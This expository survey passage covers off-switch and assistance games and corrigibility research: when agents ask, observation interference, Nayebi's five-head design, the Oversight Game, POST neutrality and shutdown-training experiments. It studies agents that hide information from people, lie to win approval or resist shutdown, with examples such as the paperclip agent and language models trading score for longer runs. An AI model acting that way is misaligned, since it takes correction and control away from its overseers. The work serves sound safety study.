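Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less often. In an example about fixing bugs, the person is a novice or an expert programmer, and her code has few, some or many bugs. Letting the agent try to fix them is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An agent that can see how many bugs there are fixes them without asking if there are many and asks otherwise, which gives an expected payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell some bugs from many, it asks only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls to 10/6.

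Giving either side more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem by the game theorists Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which extends the result about free information to people who share a payoff. But the theorem covers only the payoff, not how often the agent asks. New information lets the pair tell apart states they couldn't before, so they can take the action in new combinations of states, and the best of these may require the agent to ask more often or less often.

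### Telling each other first

Suppose the person and the agent can each send a free message before the agent moves. If the agent can report everything it has observed, the person knows all that the agent knows, so the agent can always ask. If the person can report everything she has observed, the agent never needs to ask. In the first file-deletion example, both arrangements give the ideal payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, but the person makes all the decisions in the first and none in the second. A designer who wants to keep the off switch in use should therefore make the agent report to the person, not just have the person report to the agent.

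A limited channel can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent makes one of three observations and the person one of four. The agent's first two observations have a small probability $p$ each, and the third has probability $1 - 2p$. The table gives each payoff multiplied by the probability of the agent's observation:

| Person's observation | Agent's first | Agent's second | Agent's third |
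|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(The published table has 1 where this one has 1.5. With a 1, an agent that always asks would tie for best in the case of two messages, and the change breaks the tie.)

Without messages, the agent always asks. The person says yes only on her fourth observation, and the expected payoff is 30/4 = 7.5. If the agent can choose between two messages, it asks only when it has made one of its two rare observations, and uses the message to tell her which one. On the common observation it acts without asking. The payoff rises to about 9.9, but the agent asks with probability $2p$, or 2% of the time if $p$ is 0.01. With a third message it can report every observation, so it can go back to always asking, and the payoff rises to about 10.4.

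Restricting what the person can tell the agent doesn't reliably make it ask more, either. In another constructed game, the agent asks 40% of the time when it receives a one-bit message from the person. Without the message, it asks 20% of the time and the payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

### A person who reads nothing into the question

When the agent asks only about modern code, the person can infer from being asked that its code is modern, but she might not. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a person who decides from her own observations alone and infers nothing from being asked. They think this is more realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand took only one or two steps in reasoning about each other. The agent's best policy is also much easier to compute when the person behaves this way. It can be found in polynomial time, whereas finding the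 best pair of policies for the agent and the person is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known.

The surprising results about asking survive. In the file-deletion and bug-fixing examples, she gives the same answers whether or not she draws the inference, so the agent behaves as before. But more information for her can now lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely situations and two equally likely types of code:

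| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three situations apart, she says yes only in situation 1, because situation 2 is worth −½ on average. The agent always asks, and the payoff is 2/6. If she can recognise only situation 3, she says yes in the other two, which average ¼ between them. The agent then asks about type A and switches itself off if the code is type B, for a payoff of 3/6. A person who understood that the agent asks only about type A could also get 3/6 with full information. This person doesn't understand that, so the agent prefers her to have less information.

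The same failure can let an accident happen. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which its operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects

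$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. She would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. Asking lowers the shared payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't bother, and the shelf comes down.

If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know to stop it whenever it asked. The robot assigns a probability of ½ to her being the kind of operator who would mind. When it knows of a hazard, asking is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than going ahead, or 96 more on average over all grabs. Tong also shows that repetition can help, because the operator may learn from what happens after each grab or from the robot's earlier questions. In this model, though, a question changes her willingness to step in only from the next round on.

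The robot in Tong's game can only go ahead or ask, whereas the agent in the off-switch game can also switch itself off. A robot with that option might not need the operator to understand its question. But the example shows that an agent can have a good reason to ask and still not do so because it expects the operator to misread the question.

### Less deference is not always a loss

In these games the agent and the person share a payoff, so when the agent's best policy is to act without asking, the person also expects to be better off. In the file-deletion game, an agent that always asked would lower her payoff by ¾ on average. So if an agent starts asking fewer questions, that is not by itself evidence that anything has gone wrong.

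Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about an agent avoiding shutdown even when this benefits the person in their model. People may want to know when an agent will avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is good for them. The payoff in the model also may not capture everything the person wants, because most ways of writing a payoff function can't express some kinds of preference.

Asking protects a person from the agent's errors only if she knows enough to answer well. Suppose that in the file-deletion game, running legacy code on version 2.0 also does damage that the agent's model leaves out, so its true value is −9 instead of −1. The agent still runs legacy code without asking, and the true expected payoff is (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −¼. If the agent always asked, she would refuse on both versions and get 0. If it told her which code it had and then asked, she would refuse legacy code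 on version 2.0 and get 2, the same as with the original figures.

### Hiding things from the person

An agent that always asks and always obeys can still influence the person's answer through what it lets her see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied whether an agent that fully shares her goals would ever do this. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give her a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second from the first by discarding details or adding noise.

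They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the agent's policy can allow for the interference. She may be less certain as a result, but her beliefs are still accurate on average.

If the agent has no private information, it never needs to interfere. In one example, it installs CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a machine that doesn't log errors. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the expected payoff of running the experiment is −½, so she doesn't run it. If the agent first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked. This raises the expected payoff to ½, so the agent does best to reveal its own failures.

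An agent with private information can have a good reason to hide things from the person. Suppose she asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the agent knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't tell her, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whichever she picks will work. Each deletion taken alone removes information. But if she knows the agent's rule, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because she can see which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies never has to reduce her information when the agent's policy is judged as a whole rather than action by action.

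They also prove that the agent does not need to hide anything if it can send the person unlimited free messages. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because reading messages takes time and she may not understand them.

An agent may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The agent will later have to choose for her between a machine of this kind and one with graphics chips, and doesn't know which she prefers. It can make one of the two computers look as if it had graphics chips and watch which she picks. Her choice then reveals her preference without her knowing it. The agent's policy as a whole, not just this one action, reduces her information. If the two can talk, the agent doesn't need to interfere, and a good policy would be to ask her openly.

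The last motive comes from her own mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0 and the other 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which option is better. She is noisily rational with a β of 1. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she gets about 3.86. Her choices improve slightly when she learns that 7 is at stake, but when she learns that only 1 is at stake, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time. The agent therefore shows her the summary. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the benefit is under 2%.

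Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for every product, and the agent sees the other number for some of them. The agent can hide up to four products before she chooses. When her choices were almost random, the agent did best by hiding four, which left her only one option, even though it saw only two of the numbers. As she became more rational, hiding products made less use of what she knew, and the agent did better to hide fewer. When the agent had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff. It gained more from hiding products as its private information increased.

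## Designs in which obedience does not depend on uncertainty

An agent that asks because it is uncertain may stop asking once it has learned enough, or if it expects the person to answer wrongly. If its model of the person's values is wrong, it may never have a reason to ask. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore build deference, or at least a lack of interest in avoiding shutdown, into the agent's goals.

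### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utility functions, or heads. In order of priority, they are

1. deference: +1 if the agent asks, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off;
2. switch access: 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, and as low as −1 if the agent changes that likelihood;
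3. truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise;
4. caution: 0 if the agent's move has no side effects on a range of other goals, and as low as −1 if it does;
5. task: the ordinary utility of the outcome, between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_5$ must be positive, each smaller than the one before, and must satisfy

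$$w_1 > w_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_4 + Bw_5, \qquad w_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}w_4 + Bw_5, \qquad w_4 > \frac{2B}{s}\,w_5,$$

where $s$ is the smallest penalty that the caution head gives for a side effect.

Suppose *B* is 10 and *s* is 0.5. Weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 meet the conditions. The agent is certain that a hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and equally certain that she will refuse it by mistake. In the off-switch game, it would book without asking. If none of its options affects the switch or has side effects, its totals are now as follows:

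| Option | Deference | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | −100 | 60 | 10 | −30 |
| Switch itself off | −100 | 60 | 0 | −40 |
| Ask, and accept her no | 100 | 60 | 0 | 160 |
| Ask, and lie to get a yes | 100 | −60 | 10 | 50 |

The agent asks honestly and accepts the refusal. Asking instead of acting gains it 200 from the deference head, while the most it could lose on truthfulness, caution and the task combined is 120 + 50 + 20 = 190. The first condition on the weights ensures that the gain always exceeds the largest possible loss.

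Nayebi's single-round theorem shows that under these conditions every optimal agent asks whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimises side effects. Within those limits it maximises the task utility. The theorem holds however certain the agent is and however often the person makes mistakes. Learning more never gives the agent a reason to stop asking, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise. Carey's sign error would also do less harm if it were in the task head, because the faulty agent would propose the risky action but accept a refusal.

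The theorem also covers games in which each side has private information. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, always asking yields a payoff of only 1 without messages. Nayebi's agent can send messages, and its task head gives it a reason to tell the person which code it has. Sharing the code raises the payoff to 2.

This design requires the person to answer every time. The caution head can also make the agent too cautious. With the weights above, a side effect of 0.5 carries a penalty of 25, and no task can gain more than 20. An agent that can choose what to propose would therefore propose doing nothing over a valuable action with a side effect that large.

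The designers have to specify the safety heads and the bound on the task utility correctly. If the hotel in the example were worth 500 on the task head, asking and lying to get a yes would score 540 and accepting Alice's no would score 160, so the agent would lie. If no lie would work, it would book without asking, which would score 460. The truthfulness head doesn't penalise silence, so an agent with a faulty task head could still choose true statements that lead Alice to approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the person are logically independent. For example, an agent that always asks and obeys can still do harm if the person approves harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi borrows two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that the person stops the agent whenever stopping looks better to her and that stopping is safe.

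### Many rounds and hacked agents

Real agents would have to learn the heads from data, and would do so imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent fails to ask, lies or causes side effects. With the weights above and perfect planning, the bound is 1.28 times the largest error in the agent's total utility. An error of 0.01 therefore gives at most a 1.3% chance of failure, but an error of 1 gives no guarantee, even though total utility can vary by 460. Raising the weights of the safety heads widens the margins but also magnifies any errors in those heads.

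For *T* rounds, the bound has the form

$$P(\text{failure in any round}) \leq \varepsilon\, C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t},$$

where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, *C* shrinks as the margins grow, and γ is the discount factor. The sum grows quickly because a failure in a late round barely lowers the agent's discounted total, so a slightly imperfect planner may not avoid it.

This guarantee is much weaker than the first. The theorem requires the margins to exceed anything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds, which, combined with the conditions on the weights, means that γ must be below 1/10. Over ten rounds, the sum is then more than a billion. The accompanying guarantee that the person benefits requires the task utility to average at least *B* even in the worst case, and *B* is also its maximum. The theorem is therefore of little use for an agent that plans far ahead.

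In the many-round version, every new sub-agent inherits the same five heads. An attacker might overwrite them, and Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one could build an agent that runs it and disables the off switch if the program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program will ever finish, which Turing proved impossible. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, and Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, in randomised polynomial time. In the 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi cautions that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

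### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) try to avoid constant questions by letting the agent and the person learn when oversight is worthwhile. In each round, a trained policy, which stays fixed, proposes an action. The agent decides whether to take that action or ask, while the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
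|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can't intervene if the agent doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the agent's own reasons for accepting oversight.

The main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the agent cannot harm the person. It assumes a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ of both policies changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes policy. The person's expected reward is then Φ plus a term $D$ that depends only on the agent's policy. The theorem also assumes that $D$ doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's reward, it doesn't lower Φ, so it can't lower the person's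 reward.

Suppose that acting without asking gains the agent 2, which raises Φ by 2. If the person also saves 1 in effort, she gains 3. If she instead valued being asked, so that $D$ fell by 5, she would lose 3, but the second assumption rules this out.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. If the rewards differ, even small differences can add up over many steps. When each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step and the discount factor is γ, a change that benefits the agent can lower the person's expected reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 40 for κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

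In their experiments, Overman and Bayati used a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight. They first trained a policy to cross a 10 × 12 grid, then put lava in three places on its usual routes. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. When the simulated person oversaw the agent, they replaced its move with a random safe one, without knowing where the agent was going. Over 5,000 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Both players intervened about half the time at the start and 28.2% of the time by the end.

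The second experiment used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a set of test scenarios for AI assistants that use software tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to give guests access to a smart lock without making clear who they are or how long they need it. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the person, and learned separately on 114 of the tasks. On the other 30, averaged over ten training runs, the results were as follows:

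| | Agent asks | "Person" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The two models learned to coordinate, but oversight in these tasks always prevented the harm, so the experiment didn't test whether a real person would notice a problem.

Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible exists whenever some pair of policies is safe, but they don't prove that the person and the agent will reach it. If the person never oversees, asking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and changes nothing else, and overseeing does the same to the person's payoff if the agent never asks. It is therefore also a Nash equilibrium for the agent never to ask and the person always to trust it, even when the agent is beside the lava.

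The designers also have to specify which actions are unsafe. If they leave one out, the agent has no reason to ask before taking it, and the person can't stop it. The design loses some of the original policy's performance whenever the person replaces a good action with one that is merely safe.

### Putting the shutdown instruction first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also puts obedience above the task. As in the shutdown problem, a fixed reward for shutting down can easily be too high or too low, so the reward has to depend on what the person said. If the task could be worth any amount, no finite reward is high enough, so the agent should compare options by obedience first and use the task only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning no amount of one good makes up for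 the loss of another. In Nayebi's design, ordinary numbers are enough because the task utility is bounded.

Benavoli and colleagues say that the dependence on the human's instruction is a simple idea but hard to learn from data about people's preferences. The ranking also gives the agent a reason to prevent a shutdown order if it can influence the instruction and if obeying "shut down" and obeying "carry on" count equally. The agent then prefers the instruction that lets it finish its task.

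As in their signalling game, the agent also needs uncertainty to have a reason to ask someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues argue for allowing the person's preferences to be incomplete. She may be unable to rank a quiet hotel against a central one, even after one of them adds free breakfast. If designers force her to choose, she may pick differently each time, and an agent that assumes complete preferences will treat the inconsistency as error. It may then stop asking her about hotels that she can compare. Letting her say that she can't compare two options avoids this.

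### An agent with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that the agent should have incomplete preferences. In the shutdown problem, the range of safe values for the shutdown reward shrank towards a single number. Thornley traces this fragility to the assumption that the agent can rank any two options. If such an agent is indifferent between stopping now and stopping later, the slightest improvement to either option makes the agent prefer it.

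People often lack a preference between two options, even after one of them is slightly improved. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint has chocolate chips, although they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

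A trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley first proposed training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Thornley adds that an agent with no preference among several outcomes shouldn't give anything up to make some of them more likely, just as someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin. Together, these conditions imply neutrality, meaning the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different lengths.

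Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely:

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better by one paperclip in both cases. This works even if the agent's values are bad, so the approach is robust to misspecification and to fully updated deference. But the agent doesn't ask before acting, and it keeps making paperclips until someone stops it.

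Thornley's proof also requires that resisting shutdown take resources the agent could otherwise use for its goal. If the agent could sell the off switch for parts and make an extra paperclip whatever happened next, it would do so. Carey's version of utility indifference failed in the same way. POST also does not guarantee that an agent will build only sub-agents that allow shutdown, which a solution to the shutdown problem requires.

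Another worry is that someone could exploit incomplete preferences through a series of trades, so that the agent pays for something it could have had for nothing. The agent might complete its preferences to prevent this. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses theorems to argue that such agents need not follow plainly inferior strategies. A discussion under *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* raises the possibility that the preferences would become complete in practice anyway, which it calls trammelling.

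### Training for neutrality, and its price

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button gave them more time. Each agent faced the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and earned less for choosing the same length of time again. On the second attempt, for example, repeating the first choice earned about 5% less than the normal reward, and switching earned about 5% more. The best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that time. On 200 unseen grids, these agents collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they chose than ordinary agents did, by 11% with one learning algorithm and 18% with another.

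A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each, and tested whether they would accept a lower score at every run length to make a longer run more likely. Before the training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. A fully neutral agent would never do it. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when this raised its score at every run length.

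Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax" on performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 if it doesn't press the button, or one worth 4 if it does. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

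Thornley expects agents in the wider world not to choose at random like this, since every action there leaves some chance of the agent running for any given length of time. They would pursue their goals as if they couldn't affect when they stop. This still has a drawback, because an agent that won't sacrifice anything to avoid an operator's shutdown also won't sacrifice anything to avoid an accident that would end its run.

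### Is the problem as hard as claimed?

Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown problem justifies accepting this drawback. Thorstad considers only whether it is hard to build a competent agent that stops on request when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent that wants to finish a job has a reason to keep running, but it may also have other goals, and a catastrophe would prevent it from achieving many of them. Concluding that it would resist shutdown therefore requires further assumptions about its goals and how it weighs them.

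The theorems need further assumptions. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button is unpressed will prevent a press. Thorstad replies that a person's request can change what the agent prefers. For example, a dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can also be evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in assistance games. And an agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent to defying them.

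Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. When there are many such states, most of the possible functions favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models carry lessons over to new cases; for example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

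The experimental evidence is limited too. In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, the models faced a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained when the instructions were clear. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test more situations by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and letting the agent check that the request is genuine.

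Thorstad makes a good case that the general arguments prove less than people often think, but this doesn't show that shutdown is easy. The reply that a shutdown request is evidence of danger works only if the agent's model allows for the danger and the agent trusts the person enough. Carey's faulty agent received a clear order and had no reason to obey it. Thorstad's point about what neutrality gives up still matters to a designer. In the coin example, a neutral agent loses 1 per run. If an ordinary agent would resist a necessary shutdown in one run in a thousand, and neutrality reliably prevented this, neutrality would be worth having only if each such failure caused a loss of more than 1,000.

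## Working assistants that choose when to ask

The assistance games described so far are small enough to solve exactly. Real tasks have too many possible goals and actions for that, so a working agent has to estimate what the person wants and how much it would gain by asking.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to help someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the agent can't. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The person and the agent share a reward of 1 for each block they correctly place or remove and −1 for each mistake. The agent can't ask questions in words, so it has to learn from what the person builds and undoes.

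They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which barely helped. Most of the agent's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero works better because it separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network takes the history of the game and estimates

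- which action the agent should take next;
- how much reward will follow from here;
- how likely each type of block is at each position in the finished house;
- what the person will do next.

Before each action in training, the agent simulates many possible continuations. In each one, it tries an action, draws the person's response from the network's prediction, and calculates the expected reward from the block probabilities. If it estimates that a block has a 40% chance of being right, placing it has an immediate expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent has a reason to wait and see what the person builds.

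In tests with a simulated person, the results were as follows:

| Help | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO agent | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

To improve the PPO agent, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the agent might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

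The agent's usefulness also depends on its model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games and compared eight models with the recordings. A noisily rational model, the usual assumption in the theory, predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Agents trained with it or with a similar reward-maximising model were the least helpful to people simulated by the other models. The best models imitated the recorded players and also planned ahead.

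For comparison, they trained another agent roughly as companies train chatbots, first to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate an expert human helper. This agent reduced the number of actions a simulated person took only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. They did not test the later stage in which companies train chatbots on human ratings.

In a study with 16 people, each participant built a house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with each of the two agents, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating agent's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke others like them. So the agent responds to correction, although the game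 gives people no way to switch it off.

### Reading one action as a signal

A person can also choose an action partly to inform the agent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that an agent that ignores this can be impossible to correct.

In their example, one block stands on top of another. The person wants either shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places one block, then the agent places the other. Suppose the agent initially gives A a probability of 0.2.

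A naive agent assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. If she wanted A, she would place her block at the side, and if she wanted B, she would be equally likely to place it at the side or on top. After seeing a block at the side, the agent therefore gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

The agent still assigns B the higher probability, so it places its own block on top and completes B. If she places her block on top, the agent places one at the side, which also completes B. If she wants A, she cannot get it in this round. The same happens whenever the agent's initial probability for A is below ⅓, however rational it assumes she is.

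The remedy is an agent that reasons about what she expects it to do. It works through four steps:

1. It imagines a person who acts as if alone.
2. It imagines a naive agent that expects such a person and is noisily rational, so it sometimes places the wrong block.
3. It imagines a person who anticipates that naive agent's response and chooses her action accordingly.
4. It interprets the real person's action as coming from the person in step 3.

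With a reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, and a moderate amount of noise, the person in step 3 expects the following:

| | She places a block at the side | She places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She therefore places her block at the side for A and on top for B. When the agent sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants A and completes that shape.

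Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if the best actions for each goal differ from those for every other goal and signalling the goal does not reduce the reward. In the limit of perfect rationality, the pair then does as well as if the agent had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions on each side.

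The experiments were calculations for the two shapes, without human participants. As the assumed rationality of the person increased, the naive agent's belief in A levelled off, while the other agent's belief approached certainty, even from an initial probability of 0.01. But when the imagined naive agent almost never makes mistakes, the person's two options become nearly equal in value, so her choice is a clear signal only if she is extremely rational.

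The result also depends on her knowing the convention. If she acts as if she were alone and the initial probabilities are correct, the naive agent earns 1.6 on average and the agent that looks for signals earns only 1.2, because half the people who want B start at the side. If she knows the convention, the agent that looks for signals always earns 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this agent gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. They call an agent "corrigible" if she can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at first, but they don't study shutdown.

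### Estimating the value of a question

An agent based on a language model can ask the person what she means, but she has to read the question and write a reply. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that compares the expected gain from a question with the effort it demands. The method needs no threshold tuned for each task. They applied it to problems ranging from casual games to medical diagnosis.

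Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat such a conversation as an assistance game. They call their method REVOIR. For answering questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the person might mean and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation so far. The agent rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
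2. The agent drafts an answer. The language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the draft would serve each possible intent, and the average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. The agent drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each intent, the language model plays the person and writes the reply she would give. The agent updates its probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it.
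4. The value of a question is the average rating of the new answers, minus the price of reading the question and writing the reply.
5. If the best question is worth more than answering now, the agent asks it and starts again with her real reply. Otherwise it answers.

The person sets limits on how many words she will read and write per message. Messages within these limits carry no penalty, and the penalty rises to 1 for a message twice the limit.

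One question in the test data is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user means the 1947 film and a 0.3 probability that she means the remake. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering "Gwenn" has an expected value of 0.7. If the agent asks which film she means, it will be able to answer correctly. With 0.1 deducted for asking, that is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure that she meant the 1947 film, answering immediately would be worth 0.95, so it should do that instead.

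The comparison changes if she can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction also has a price of 0.1. With probability 0.3 "Gwenn" is wrong, and she corrects the agent, which then gives the right answer. Answering first is now worth

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.97,$$

which is more than the 0.9 from asking. The agent should guess, because she will need to write something only 30% of the time.

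This is a good reason to guess an actor's name, but not to guess which file to delete. If a wrong action did 2 units of damage before the user could correct it, acting first would be worth 0.97 − 0.6 = 0.37, and the agent should ask. REVOIR's general model can include a penalty for wrong actions, but the question-answering tests penalize only words.

### How well REVOIR performed

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a collection of ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the person and another scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. With a small version of the Llama 3.1 model and no corrections allowed, they obtained these results:

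| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without asking | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Reason step by step, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Choose among 20 such attempts | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Answer after seeing the correct answer | 0 | 0.62 |

REVOIR's main advantage is needing fewer questions or less computation. Choosing among 20 attempts scored slightly higher than REVOIR with the highest limits but processed more than three times as much text. When the simulated person could correct answers, REVOIR with the highest limits asked only 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections on average. It was also fairly robust to an inattentive person who brushed off a fifth of the questions.

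Nine people checked samples of the conversations. They agreed with the simulated person about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, and when they preferred one of two answers, their choice matched the scoring model's in 41 of 57 cases. One weakness of the scoring model is that it didn't penalise long answers. One version of Google's Gemini asked nothing and scored higher than every method that asked questions, because it listed answers for several interpretations. For the Santa question, it named actors from five versions of the story.

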